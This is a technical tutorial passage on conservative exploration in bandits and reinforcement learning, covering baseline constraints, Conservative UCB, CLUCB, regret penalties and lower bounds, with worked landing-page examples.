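Certificates adapt to the data, but the proven limits on their width are no more encouraging. For an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, Dann and colleagues bound the number of episodes with a certificate above ε by SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, up to constants and logarithms. For an eight-week treatment with 10 patient states, three drugs and up to one point per week, the formula gives a limit of about 156,000 patients with a certificate wider than one point. Far fewer patients may get certificates that wide in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

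A better proof could improve the constants but not the 1/√t rate. Protection from the first round therefore has to come from something the operator already knows, usually a baseline policy. An algorithm can always keep a promise to do "not much worse than the baseline", even with no data, because it can run the baseline.

Certificates can also use a baseline. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) bounds the difference between a new policy and the baseline directly. Suppose the new policy's page and the baseline's page contain the same photo, and the photo's effect on the click rate is uncertain. Separate intervals for the two pages would each include that uncertainty, but it cancels in the difference. In Cheng's experiments, this tighter test greatly reduced how often the algorithm had to fall back on the baseline.

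### The cumulative baseline constraint

The standard promise of this kind comes from Wu and colleagues. Let μ₀ be the baseline's expected reward per round and α the conservative level, the fraction of that reward the learner may lose. The cumulative baseline constraint requires

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀ for every round t

The budget is the left side minus the right side. For Zonlex, the current page converts 10% of visitors and α is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.09 expected conversions per visitor. Showing the current page adds 0.01 to the budget. Showing a 4% design subtracts 0.05, so five showings of the current page offset one of the 4% design. The budget starts at zero, so the first visitor must see the current page or another page known to convert at least 9%.

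A requirement that holds for every round is stricter than one that holds only at the end of the run. Wu and colleagues tested an earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, which meets the requirement only at the end. In their simulations, it had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds, when Zonlex's manager is worried about cash.

Even so, the constraint permits substantial losses. After 1,000 showings of the current page, the permitted loss is 10 expected conversions, enough to show 111 visitors in a row a page from which nobody buys. This allowance grows with traffic, reaching 10,000 conversions after a million visitors. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a stricter limit, under which the expected loss relative to the baseline may grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

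Wu and colleagues' definition involves several choices, and an operator who wants a different kind of protection can change them.

**Expected or actual reward.** The formula adds up the expected rewards of the chosen arms, although a manager receives only actual rewards. But a constraint on actual rewards can fail through bad luck alone. If Zonlex shows its current page to the first visitor, there is a 90% chance of no sale, which would put actual conversions below the floor of 0.09. Even if Zonlex showed only the current page, actual conversions would be below 90% of their expected total about 13% of the time after 1,000 visitors, and almost never after 10,000. Garcelon and colleagues make the same point about MDPs, where even the best policy can violate such a constraint unless the operator adds an allowance that grows like √t. The problem is easier when the baseline gives a known, constant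 reward, as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes.

A guarantee on the running total of reward lets good rounds make up for bad ones. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) adopts a stricter guarantee, which requires the expected reward in every round to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Under that rule, Zonlex could never show anyone a 4% design, however large its past surplus.

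**With high probability or on average.** A high-probability guarantee allows the constraint to fail in a fraction δ of runs and doesn't limit the loss in them. An average guarantee applies to the total reward averaged over all possible runs, so many good runs can offset a few terrible ones. Wu and colleagues show how to derive an average guarantee from a high-probability one. Suppose the algorithm loses at most 9.09% of the baseline's reward in 99% of runs. Even if it earned nothing in the other 1%, it would still average at least 0.99 × 0.9091 ≈ 90% of the baseline's reward.

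For MDPs, Garcelon and colleagues use the bandit formula with policies in place of arms. They require that, with high probability, the values of the policies the algorithm ran over k episodes sum to at least (1 − α)k times the baseline's value. They reject the average over runs because an operator sees only one run and cannot estimate what the others would have looked like.

### Limits on a different quantity

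"Safe" reinforcement learning often means limiting harms that the reward doesn't measure. For example, if the reward for a diabetes treatment is good average blood sugar, a hospital may also want to limit the number of dangerous lows. The usual model is a constrained MDP, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy is acceptable only if its expected total cost is at most a threshold d. There may be several costs, each with its own threshold, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the most popular ways to formulate safety, partly because costs then have the same mathematical structure as rewards.

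A policy can meet a baseline constraint and still exceed a cost limit. For example, a new insulin dosing policy could improve average blood sugar but double the number of dangerous lows. Conversely, a policy could avoid every low by giving too little insulin, but earn much less reward than the baseline.

The two also differ in what they require while the algorithm is learning. The definition of a constrained MDP describes which final policy is acceptable and leaves the intermediate policies open. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the typical method for solving one is to look for

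min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d) ]

where J_r and J_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost. The number λ acts as a price on cost. If the price is too low during the search, the policy that maximises the bracket may exceed the limit. An algorithm that runs such policies on real patients needs a further guarantee to keep them within the limit during learning.

The table compares the promises. All of them except the last hold only with probability 1 − δ in their usual form.

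| Promise | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear regret | Losing a fixed average amount per round forever | Very bad rounds at any time, if they become rare |
| PAC | More than a set number of rounds with a gap above ε | A loss just under ε in every round |
| Uniform-PAC | Too many rounds above any ε; never converging to the best policy | A very bad round late in the run |
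| Uniform last-iterate | A large gap late in the run | Almost anything early in the run |
| Policy certificate, mistake version | Running a policy without a valid bound on its quality; too many wide certificates | Bad policies, if nobody acts on the certificates |
| Cumulative baseline constraint | Total expected reward below (1 − α) of the baseline's at any time | A run of bad rounds paid for by earlier ones; unlucky actual rewards |
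| Cost limit in a constrained MDP | A final policy whose expected cost exceeds d | Reward below the baseline's; excess cost during learning |

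## How can a bandit algorithm explore without falling below a baseline?

An algorithm can satisfy the cumulative baseline constraint by treating exploration as something it has to pay for. The payment comes out of the budget that Wu and colleagues define, which must never drop below zero. Let N₀ be the number of rounds so far in which the algorithm played the baseline, and N_i the number in which it played alternative arm i, whose expected reward is μ_i. Sorting the rounds by arm gives the budget after t rounds as

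Z_t = αμ₀ × N₀ − Σ N_i × [(1 − α)μ₀ − μ_i]

Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each play of an arm i whose mean μ_i is below (1 − α)μ₀ subtracts the difference. In the ten-visitor example, the three landing pages have click rates of 0.5 for page A (the baseline), 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 clicks per visitor, so showing A adds 0.05 to the budget, showing B adds 0.15, and showing C subtracts 0.25. A page with a click rate of 0.48 would add 0.03, although it is slightly worse than the baseline.

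The click rates of B and C are unknown, so the algorithm can't compute its budget. Before running a trial, it needs a reliable way to check that the trial fits within that budget.

### Saving first and exploring later

If Zonlex plans for five years, it could show page A until it has earned enough clicks to satisfy the constraint even if nobody clicked again. With α = 0.1, this takes 90% of the period, or four and a half years, and leaves six months to learn and to use what it has learned.

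Wu and colleagues describe a less extreme version called BudgetFirst. It relies on a regret bound for an ordinary UCB algorithm. Suppose that, with high probability, UCB's regret over all n rounds is at most R. Its total expected reward is then at most R below what the best arm would have earned, and so at most R below what the baseline would have earned. BudgetFirst plays the baseline for the first

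t₀ = R / (αμ₀)

rounds, which saves exactly R, and then runs UCB without any further checks. The savings cover every loss that the regret bound allows.

The wait can be very long. R grows roughly as √(Kn), where K is the number of alternatives. With nine alternatives, and leaving out constants and logarithms, R = 3√n. For 10,000 visitors this is 300 clicks, so Zonlex has to show page A to the first 300 / 0.05 = 6,000 of them. If page B is the best page, each of those visitors costs Zonlex 0.1 clicks compared with B, for a total of 600 on top of UCB's own 300. For a million visitors, the wait is 60,000 visitors and costs 6,000 clicks on top of 3,000. If Δ₀ is the baseline's suboptimality gap, the total regret can be as high as

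R × [1 + Δ₀ / (αμ₀)]

The constraint therefore multiplies the regret, here by three. With α = 0.01 it would multiply it by 21.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most of this waiting is unnecessary. The original calculation saves enough to cover the regret of all n rounds, but UCB also earns budget while it runs. The best arm exceeds the floor by Δ₀ + αμ₀ in every round, and UCB plays nearly as well as the best arm once it has learned enough. If its regret after m exploratory rounds is at most C√m, the budget it has used up by then is at most

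C√m − (Δ₀ + αμ₀) × m

The first term grows more and more slowly, while the second grows at a constant rate. The expression therefore reaches a maximum of C² / [4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)] and then falls. With C = 3, Δ₀ = 0.1 and αμ₀ = 0.05, the maximum is 15 clicks, after 100 exploratory rounds. Zonlex can save 15 clicks by showing page A to 300 visitors, and apart from logarithmic factors this number is the same for 10,000 visitors as for a million. Zonlex now loses 30 clicks by waiting in both cases, so the penalty adds a fixed amount to the regret.

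This calculation uses Δ₀, which the operator seldom knows before exploring. Zonlex could set it to zero, the most cautious value. The maximum is then 45 clicks, and the wait is 900 visitors. But however the operator computes the wait, the algorithm learns nothing about the alternatives while it waits, and it can't start exploring earlier even if they are harmless.

### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, saves only enough for the next trial and checks the budget before each one. In its simplest form it knows the baseline's expected reward μ₀ from long experience, although a variant can estimate μ₀ as it goes. In round t it does the following:

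1. For each alternative, compute the average reward so far and the confidence radius. The upper bound U_i is the average plus the radius. The lower bound L_i is the average minus the radius, or zero if that is negative. For the baseline, both bounds equal μ₀.
2. Find the arm J with the highest upper bound. This is the arm that ordinary UCB would play.
3. Compute a lower bound on what the budget will be if the algorithm plays J now:
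   ξ = μ₀N₀ + Σ L_iN_i + L_J − (1 − α) × t × μ₀
4. If ξ is at least zero, play J. Otherwise fall back to the baseline.
5. Record the reward, update the average and count of the arm played, and go on to the next round.

Zero is always a valid lower bound in step 1 because expected rewards cannot be negative. Without this cut-off, an arm with no data would have a lower bound of minus infinity, and the algorithm would never try it.

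The provable budget ξ counts every past play of arm i at the current lower bound L_i, including plays made when the bound was much lower. New data about an arm can therefore increase the budget by raising the value of earlier plays.

The confidence intervals have to hold after every possible number of plays, because the algorithm checks them in every round. Wu and colleagues give a simple radius that achieves this. Their formula allows for noisier rewards than clicks, and for rewards between 0 and 1 half its width is enough:

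radius = √( log(Kn³/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm. The radius depends only on the arm's own plays. If the baseline ever has the highest upper bound, no alternative's interval changes afterwards, and the algorithm plays the baseline forever. This is the right decision if the intervals hold, since no alternative can then be better than the baseline.

### Nine baseline rounds for one trial

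Suppose page B is the only alternative to page A, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Assume again that B's observed average always equals its true click rate of 0.6. B's upper bound is then always above 0.5, so B is the optimistic choice in every round, and only the budget check can stop the algorithm from showing it.

In round 1 the algorithm has no savings, and B's lower bound is zero. If the algorithm showed B and nobody clicked, the total would be 0.45 below the floor. So it shows A, which adds 0.05 to the savings.

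| Round | Provable budget if B comes next | Page shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | A |
| 2 | −0.40 | A |
| 9 | −0.05 | A |
| 10 | 0 | B |
| 11 | −0.45 | A |
| 20 | 0 | B |

The algorithm must show A nine times before it can try B once. The first trial uses up the whole margin it has built up, so it has to start building it again in round 11. It continues to show B to one visitor in ten until B's lower bound rises above zero. After ten trials, the radius is still 0.70, so given the data, B's long-run click rate could still be zero.

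The lower bound first becomes positive after the 16th trial, in round 160. The next table shows how the number of rounds needed for each trial falls from there.

| Trials of B so far | Lower bound for B | Showings of A needed in total before the next trial | Round of the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 144 | 160 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 152 | 169 |
| 17 | 0.019 | 156 | 174 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 167 | 188 |
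| 30 | 0.131 | 198 | 229 |
| 50 | 0.216 | 239 | 290 |
| 100 | 0.310 | 283 | 384 |
| 122 | 0.333 | 289 | 412 |

The 18th trial of B needs only four more showings of A because it lowers the provable budget by a net 0.21. B's lower bound is still just 0.019, so the trial uses 0.45 − 0.019 = 0.431 of the budget, which alone would take almost nine showings to cover. But the bound has also risen by 0.013, and applying that rise to the 17 earlier trials adds about 0.22 back.

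Page B gets 10% of the first 160 visitors, 27% of the next 130, 59% of the next 121, and everyone from the 412th on. B's lower bound is then only 0.333, well below the floor of 0.45, so each new trial still counts as a shortfall. But as the lower bound rises, so does the value credited to earlier trials, and that gain now offsets about the whole shortfall from a new trial and soon exceeds it. If the algorithm instead fixed each trial's shortfall at the time of the trial, it would need to show A nearly 900 times rather than 289.

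Even with this revaluation, the algorithm is much more cautious than it needs to be. After round 160 the true budget is 9.6 clicks, enough to show 21 visitors a page that nobody clicks on, while the provable budget is zero. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) identifies loose lower bounds as one of two main reasons why such algorithms fall back on the baseline too often. In the paper's simulation, a version given the true budget had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. One remedy, used in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, is to count the rewards received so far instead of their lower bounds, and to assume that only the next trial might earn nothing.

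The caution is more useful when the alternative is bad. If page C, with a click rate of 0.2, replaces page B, C's lower bound stays at zero, so the algorithm must show A nine times for every trial of C. After 93 trials, in round 930, C's upper bound drops below 0.5 and the algorithm shows A from then on. Ordinary UCB with the same intervals would also need 93 trials, but it would run them on the first 93 visitors and get about 19 clicks, when A would have produced about 47. Conservative UCB spreads the same number of trials over 930 visitors, and its total clicks by then are 94% of what A alone would have produced.

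More alternatives make the slow phase longer, because the algorithm has to spread the same savings across all of them. With nine alternatives, each with a click rate of 0.6, it divides its trials evenly among them. The intervals are slightly wider because more of them have to hold at once, so each page needs 20 trials before its lower bound becomes positive. The algorithm therefore shows page A to nine visitors in ten for about the first 1,700 rounds.

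### Why the constraint holds

Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, they assume that all the confidence intervals hold, which happens with at least that probability, and go through the rounds one by one.

1. Before the first round, the budget is zero.
2. Suppose the budget is at least zero before some round and the algorithm plays an alternative in that round. It does so only if ξ is at least zero. Every lower bound in ξ is at or below the true expected reward, so the true budget after the round is at least ξ, and therefore at least zero.
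3. Suppose instead that the algorithm plays the baseline. The true budget rises by αμ₀, so it is still at least zero.

One of the last two steps applies to every round, so the budget never becomes negative.

The provable budget can become negative. If B gives a run of unluckily low rewards, its average and lower bound fall, so its past trials count for less in the budget. The algorithm then plays the baseline until the provable budget recovers. The constraint still holds, because the true budget was at least zero before the low rewards and baseline rounds can only increase it.

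The proof does not depend on how the algorithm chose J in step 2. Optimism affects how quickly the algorithm learns, but the budget check would enforce the constraint with any other rule for proposing an arm. Yang and colleagues use this to make a class of existing algorithms conservative, provided that the algorithm can compute lower bounds for the policies it proposes. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) adds a baseline constraint to two existing algorithms that learn from comparisons between pairs of items.

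The proof depends on the confidence intervals containing the true click rates. If page C gets many lucky clicks early on and its lower bound rises above its true click rate, the algorithm will overestimate its budget and may explore more than the actual budget allows.

### Choosing a better fallback

When the budget is too small to risk the optimistic arm, Wu and colleagues recommend in practice playing the arm with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline. The baseline's lower bound is μ₀, so the highest lower bound is at least μ₀. If the confidence intervals hold, the arm with that bound earns at least as much as the baseline and adds at least as much to the budget.

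In theory, a different fallback improves the regret by at most a constant factor. Wu and colleagues omit the full proof but give two reasons. First, Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is already close to the lowest that any algorithm can achieve under the constraint. Second, UCB plays all arms about equally often until some of them prove to be worse. By the time one alternative is provably better than the baseline, the algorithm has also collected a lot of data on the others, and it will soon be able to play whichever arm UCB selects without violating the constraint.

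In the example, page B's lower bound reaches 0.5 only after about 1,200 trials. The algorithm last falls back to A in round 411, after 122 trials, so the better fallback would have changed nothing. A better fallback would be more useful if Zonlex had already tested B thoroughly and were now adding several unknown pages, because B could then replace A as the fallback from the first day.

Garcelon and colleagues point out a weakness of this fallback, which is that an arm with a high lower bound often has a narrow interval, so playing it teaches the algorithm little. They propose choosing the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the budget check. Suppose the provable budget before the round is 0.2 clicks and there are three alternatives to page A:

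| Page | Confidence interval | Effect on the provable budget |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 to 0.90 | −0.45 |
| E | 0.30 to 0.80 | −0.15 |
| F | 0.52 to 0.60 | +0.07 |

Ordinary UCB would show page D, whose possible loss exceeds the budget. Conservative UCB would show A, and Wu and colleagues' variant would show F. Garcelon and colleagues' rule shows E, which could turn out to be much better than F. E has passed the same budget check, so the safety proof still applies. In their simulations with separate arms, this rule reduced regret by much more than falling back to the arm with the highest lower bound did.

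### One check for all past trials in a linear model

Conservative UCB has to test every page separately, and it can't tell whether a page suits some visitors better than others. Kazerouni and colleagues extend it to contextual linear bandits, in which each action has a list of d numerical features that may depend on the current visitor. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features:

expected reward = ⟨θ*, φ⟩ = θ*₁φ₁ + θ*₂φ₂ + … + θ*_dφ_d

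The weights θ* are unknown but the same for all actions and visitors. A click on one page therefore provides information about other pages with similar features, so the algorithm may be able to prove that a page is good enough before showing it to anyone.

Their algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear UCB), estimates the weights by regularised least squares, which means finding the weights that best fit the rewards so far, with a small penalty λ on large weights. Call the estimate θ̂. Around it, the algorithm builds a confidence ellipsoid that contains all plausible weights:

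C = { θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β² }

The matrix V equals λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over all exploratory actions so far, so it records how much data there is in each direction. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others. Its overall size is

β = σ√( d × log( (1 + (m + 1)D²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ × B

where m is the number of exploratory actions so far, σ describes the noise in the rewards, and D and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* in every round.

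In each round, CLUCB finds the action with the highest expected reward under any weights in the ellipsoid. Let φ' be the features of this action, and let z be the sum of the features of all exploratory actions so far. CLUCB plays the action only if

(baseline rewards earned so far) + min over θ in C of ⟨θ, z + φ'⟩ ≥ (1 − α) × (what the baseline alone would have earned)

and otherwise plays the baseline's action. The rewards here are expected ones, and the right side includes the current round. The minimum is the total under the worst plausible weights, and it has a simple formula. For x = z + φ', it is

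⟨θ̂, x⟩ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

A single check can cover all past trials because the model is linear. The expected reward of two actions together is ⟨θ, φ₁⟩ + ⟨θ, φ₂⟩, which equals ⟨θ, φ₁ + φ₂⟩. CLUCB therefore only needs to store the vector z instead of a lower bound for each past action, and z has d numbers however long the algorithm runs.

Checking all trials together also gives a better lower bound than checking them separately. Suppose Zonlex has shown page B to 50 returning visitors, with features (1, 1), and 50 new visitors, with features (1, −1). The first weight is B's average click rate, and the second is how much the rate for returning visitors differs from that average. The estimated weights are (0.6, 0), and the confidence region is a circle of radius 0.2 around them.

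For a returning visitor, the worst weights in the circle give a click rate of 0.6 − 0.2√2 ≈ 0.32. The worst weights for a new visitor give the same rate, but they are a different set. Under the first set, returning visitors like B less than new ones do, and under the second they like it more. Adding the separate lower bounds for all 100 visitors gives 31.7 clicks, although no single set of weights makes both groups respond that badly. The joint check uses one set of weights for everyone. The features add up to (100, 0), so the uncertain difference between the groups cancels out, and the lower bound is 60 − 20 = 40 clicks.

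The floor for 100 visitors is 45 clicks. Zonlex needs 100 showings of page A to cover the shortfall with the joint bound, and would need 266 with separate bounds. The joint bound is never the lower of the two, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality).

Like Conservative UCB, CLUCB revalues past trials with the current data. Cheng measured the effect of this in a simulated linear problem where all the earlier records came from the baseline. An algorithm that kept its old lower bounds fell back to the baseline in 91.8% of rounds, compared with 12.1% for one that also revalued its past choices. Cheng's algorithm keeps the old bound whenever the new one is lower. This can happen because a new ellipsoid does not always lie inside the previous one. If both ellipsoids contain the true weights, both bounds are valid, so the algorithm can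 safely use the higher one.

CLUCB's check does not cut off predicted rewards at zero, which delays its first trial. Before it has any data, the algorithm allows all weight vectors up to length B. If some of them predict a reward of −1 for the first action, it has to accumulate 1.45 clicks instead of 0.45, which takes 29 rounds rather than nine with page A as the baseline. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an operator could add the cut-off without weakening the guarantee.

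The safety proof is the same as before, with the ellipsoid in place of the separate intervals. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, and the constraint holds for every set of weights in the ellipsoid, then the constraint holds for the true weights. In the published version, Kazerouni and colleagues conclude that CLUCB "performs no worse than the baseline policy at all rounds", but their theorem proves only the cumulative constraint, which lets total reward fall below the baseline's by up to a fraction α.

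## How much learning does the baseline guarantee cost?

When Conservative UCB falls back on the baseline, its regret grows by Δ₀, the baseline's suboptimality gap. The price of the guarantee therefore depends on how often the algorithm has to fall back. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret over n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

K is the number of alternatives to the baseline, and αμ₀ is the amount each baseline round adds to the budget. L is a logarithmic factor from the confidence intervals, whose radius after s plays is at most √(L/s). With K = 4, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/10,000, L is about 76 for the simplest valid intervals and about 18 for the tighter ones that Wu and colleagues recommend for practical use.

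The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the regret added by the constraint. With K = 4 and αμ₀ = 0.05, and leaving out L, the first term grows from 200 after 10,000 rounds to 2,000 after a million, while the second stays at 80. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, BudgetFirst multiplies the whole regret instead, so the regret it adds keeps growing with n.

A more detailed version of the bound shows which alternatives make the constraint expensive. If Δᵢ is the suboptimality gap of alternative i, the main part of the penalty is

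(6L / αμ₀) × Σ Δ₀ / max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}

An alternative much worse than the baseline adds little to this sum, because the algorithm soon has enough data to drop it. The ratio is largest, at 2, for an alternative halfway between the baseline and the best arm. Such an arm is hard to distinguish from the best arm and adds less to the budget. If the algorithm has to estimate μ₀ as it goes, the 6 becomes a 7.

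### Counting the baseline rounds

The budget calculation by Yang and colleagues, which shortened BudgetFirst's initial wait, also gives a sharper formula for the price. An exploring algorithm with regret of at most C√m after m exploratory rounds needs a budget of at most C² / [4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)], however long it explores. Each baseline round supplies αμ₀, so C² / [4αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)] baseline rounds are enough, and each of them costs Δ₀ in regret. With K arms, C² is about K, apart from logarithms. Dropping the constant, the price is therefore of order

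KΔ₀ / [αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)]

The number of rounds n does not appear, which is why the cost is added to the regret and does not multiply it.

This calculation assumes that the algorithm can use its whole true budget, but Conservative UCB can use only the part it can verify from its lower confidence bounds. Yang and colleagues account for this by assuming that, over m exploratory rounds, the lower bounds fall short of the true values by at most another C√m in total. This doubles C in the calculation, so the required budget is four times as large. The added regret stays of the same order, and the algorithm does not need to know Δ₀.

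The table applies the formula to five arms and a baseline with μ₀ = 0.5, with constants and logarithms dropped.

| Baseline's gap Δ₀ | Baseline rounds, α = 0.1 | Price, α = 0.1 | Baseline rounds, α = 0.01 | Price, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 667 | 67 | 9,524 | 952 |
| 0.01 | 1,667 | 17 | 66,667 | 667 |
| 0.001 | 1,961 | 2 | 166,667 | 167 |

For comparison, √(Kn) is about 224 after 10,000 rounds. With a gap of 0.1, a tolerance of 10% adds less than a third to that, but a tolerance of 1% adds more than four times as much. At 1%, the total is about 1,180, which exceeds the 1,000 that Zonlex would lose by showing the baseline to all 10,000 visitors. Over 100,000 visitors, learning is worthwhile at the same tolerance, with a total of about 1,660 compared with 10,000 for always showing the baseline.

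A nearly optimal baseline makes caution cheap, although the algorithm has to play it more often. Exploration earns less budget when the best arm is only slightly better than the baseline, so more of the budget has to come from baseline rounds. But each of those rounds loses very little. Whether a baseline counts as nearly optimal depends on how its gap compares with αμ₀. At α = 0.1, αμ₀ is 0.05 and a gap of 0.01 is small. At α = 0.01, αμ₀ is only 0.005, and the same gap still leads to a price of 667. (A short run cannot reach that figure, since 10,000 baseline rounds with a gap of 0.01 lose only 100.)

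In a linear bandit, the number of features d replaces √K, so C² = d². Ten features affect the formula as much as 100 separate arms, however many actions there are. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for linear bandits, so CLUCB, the linear algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, is close to the best possible.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the price

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, studied how keeping regret unusually low relative to one favoured arm, such as a company's existing strategy, increases regret relative to other arms. If the worst-case regret relative to the favoured arm is B, the worst-case regret relative to some other arm is at least of order nK/B. The baseline constraint allows the learner to fall αμ₀n behind the baseline over n rounds. Setting B to this amount gives nK / (αμ₀n) = K / (αμ₀), which is the second term of Wu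 and colleagues' bound without the factor L.

The same trade-off means that an absolute cap on losses limits learning far more than a percentage cap. If Zonlex could tolerate losing only 100 clicks relative to its current page, however long it ran the algorithm, B would be 100. With four alternatives, the worst-case regret relative to another page would be of order 4n/100. This grows in proportion to n, so the algorithm might never switch to a better page. This happens because a bandit algorithm observes the reward of only the arm it plays. Lattimore points out that a learner that sees every arm's reward in every round can have constant regret relative to one arm with almost no increase in its regret relative to the others.

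Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds even if the learner knows μ₀. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and if n is large enough, every algorithm that satisfies the constraint on average has some problem on which its expected regret is at least the larger of

√(Kn) / 7.2 and K / (51.5 αμ₀)

The second figure comes from a problem in which each of the K alternatives is worse than the baseline by a small amount Δ. The learner has to rule out the possibility that one of them is better by Δ. This takes at least about 1/(4Δ²) trials of each alternative, for a total loss of K/(4Δ). If Δ = K / (4αμ₀n), that loss is αμ₀n, which is all the constraint allows. A learner that respects the constraint therefore cannot try every alternative enough times. If one of them is better, the learner loses about Δ per round by missing it, or K / (4αμ₀) over n rounds. The rest of the proof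 accounts for chance and reduces the constant.

With four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the second figure is larger only when α is below about 0.6%. For looser constraints, the bound is the same as without a baseline, apart from constants.

This lower bound seems to contradict the formula of Yang and colleagues, which equals K / (αμ₀) multiplied by Δ₀ / (αμ₀ + Δ₀) and can therefore be much smaller. They explain that in Wu and colleagues' hard problem the extra factor is always above 0.9, so the two results agree there. They also prove a lower bound that includes the factor and matches their upper bound up to constants and logarithms. The argument considers two cases:

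- If the learner plays the baseline very often, those rounds alone produce the regret in the formula.
- If it plays the baseline less often, its other rounds amount to an ordinary bandit algorithm. On some problem, that algorithm has regret of order √(Km) after m rounds and needs a budget of order K / (αμ₀ + Δ₀). Only baseline rounds can supply this budget, so the learner must play the baseline often after all.

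### The value of exploring early

Wu and colleagues' lower bound on regret uses the constraint only at the final round, n, so it also applies to algorithms that may break the constraint in every earlier round. Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret is within a logarithmic factor of this bound. In the worst case, then, enforcing the constraint in every round rather than only at the end increases regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

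On a particular problem, the difference can still be large. Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with mean reward 0.5 and four alternatives with means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. They ran each algorithm for 10,000 rounds at values of α between 0 and 1, and averaged about 4,000 runs for each result. Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the constraint only at the end, had lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early.

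At α = 0.1, the constraint allows a total loss of 500 relative to the baseline by round 10,000. Unbalanced MOSS can incur much of this loss in the early rounds and make up for it later, whereas Conservative UCB may be at most 5 behind after 100 rounds. Unbalanced MOSS protects the baseline only by lowering each arm's upper bound by a fixed amount. In the simulation, this amount is 0.028 for the alternatives and 0.014 for the baseline. These reductions are too small to prevent early trials of the alternatives.

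Wu and colleagues also fixed α at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds. Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB, as one would expect if the penalty adds to regret rather than multiplying it. Having to learn μ₀ made relatively little difference. These results come from a single set of arms with a slightly suboptimal baseline, and the relative increase in regret can vary a good deal. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, adding a baseline constraint multiplied regret by 1.39 in one experiment and 2.69 in another.

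The theorem is little help in predicting such figures. For the five simulated arms at α = 0.1, the gap-dependent penalty comes to about 5,400 even with the tighter confidence intervals, while playing the baseline in all 10,000 rounds would lose only 1,000. An operator can use the formulas to see how the loss caused by the guarantee changes with α or the number of arms, but needs a simulation to estimate its size.

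### Adversarial rewards

The results so far assume that each arm's average reward stays the same. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, even one designed to mislead the algorithm. To guard against this, the algorithm chooses arms partly at random. Its regret is the total reward of the best single arm in hindsight minus its own total reward. Guarantees for this setting also cover pages whose popularity changes unpredictably.

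Wu and colleagues assume that the baseline still gives a reward of exactly μ₀ in every round. Their strategy keeps a running total of the rewards it has received. If the constraint would hold even with a reward of zero in the next round, an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm chooses the arm. Otherwise, the strategy plays the baseline.

If the underlying algorithm has regret of at most C√t after t rounds, the strategy stops falling back once αμ₀t exceeds C√t, apart from a small correction. This happens at about

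t = C² / (αμ₀)²

Wu and colleagues' proof allows for a loss of 1 in every round up to that point. Since C² is about K, the penalty is of order K / (αμ₀)², ignoring logarithms. With four alternatives and μ₀ = 0.5, this is 1,600 at α = 0.1 and 160,000 at α = 0.01, compared with 80 and 800 for fixed averages.

With fixed averages, the number of baseline rounds can also be as high as K / (αμ₀)², but only when the baseline is almost as good as the best arm, so each baseline round loses little reward. If the baseline is much worse, the gains from exploration soon make up for its losses, and the algorithm needs fewer baseline rounds. With adversarial rewards, an alternative may give low rewards while the algorithm explores and high rewards while it plays the baseline, so the algorithm may need many baseline rounds and lose a lot in each.

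Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the larger penalty reflects a poor algorithm, a loose proof or a harder problem. The larger penalty is not necessary if the constraint only has to hold on average and at the end. Lattimore adapted Exp3, a standard adversarial algorithm, to start with extra weight on a favoured arm. With a suitable starting weight, the adapted algorithm has regret of order √(Kn) + K / (αμ₀), ignoring logarithms. But it does not satisfy the constraint in every round, and Lattimore did not know whether its regret was the best possible.

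Later work studies a stricter guarantee: the expected loss relative to the baseline stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs. Lattimore's result rules this out for a baseline that always plays the same arm, unless regret relative to other arms is allowed to grow linearly. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that bandit algorithms can achieve this guarantee only under extra assumptions about the baseline. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) therefore assume a randomized baseline that plays every arm with probability at least p.

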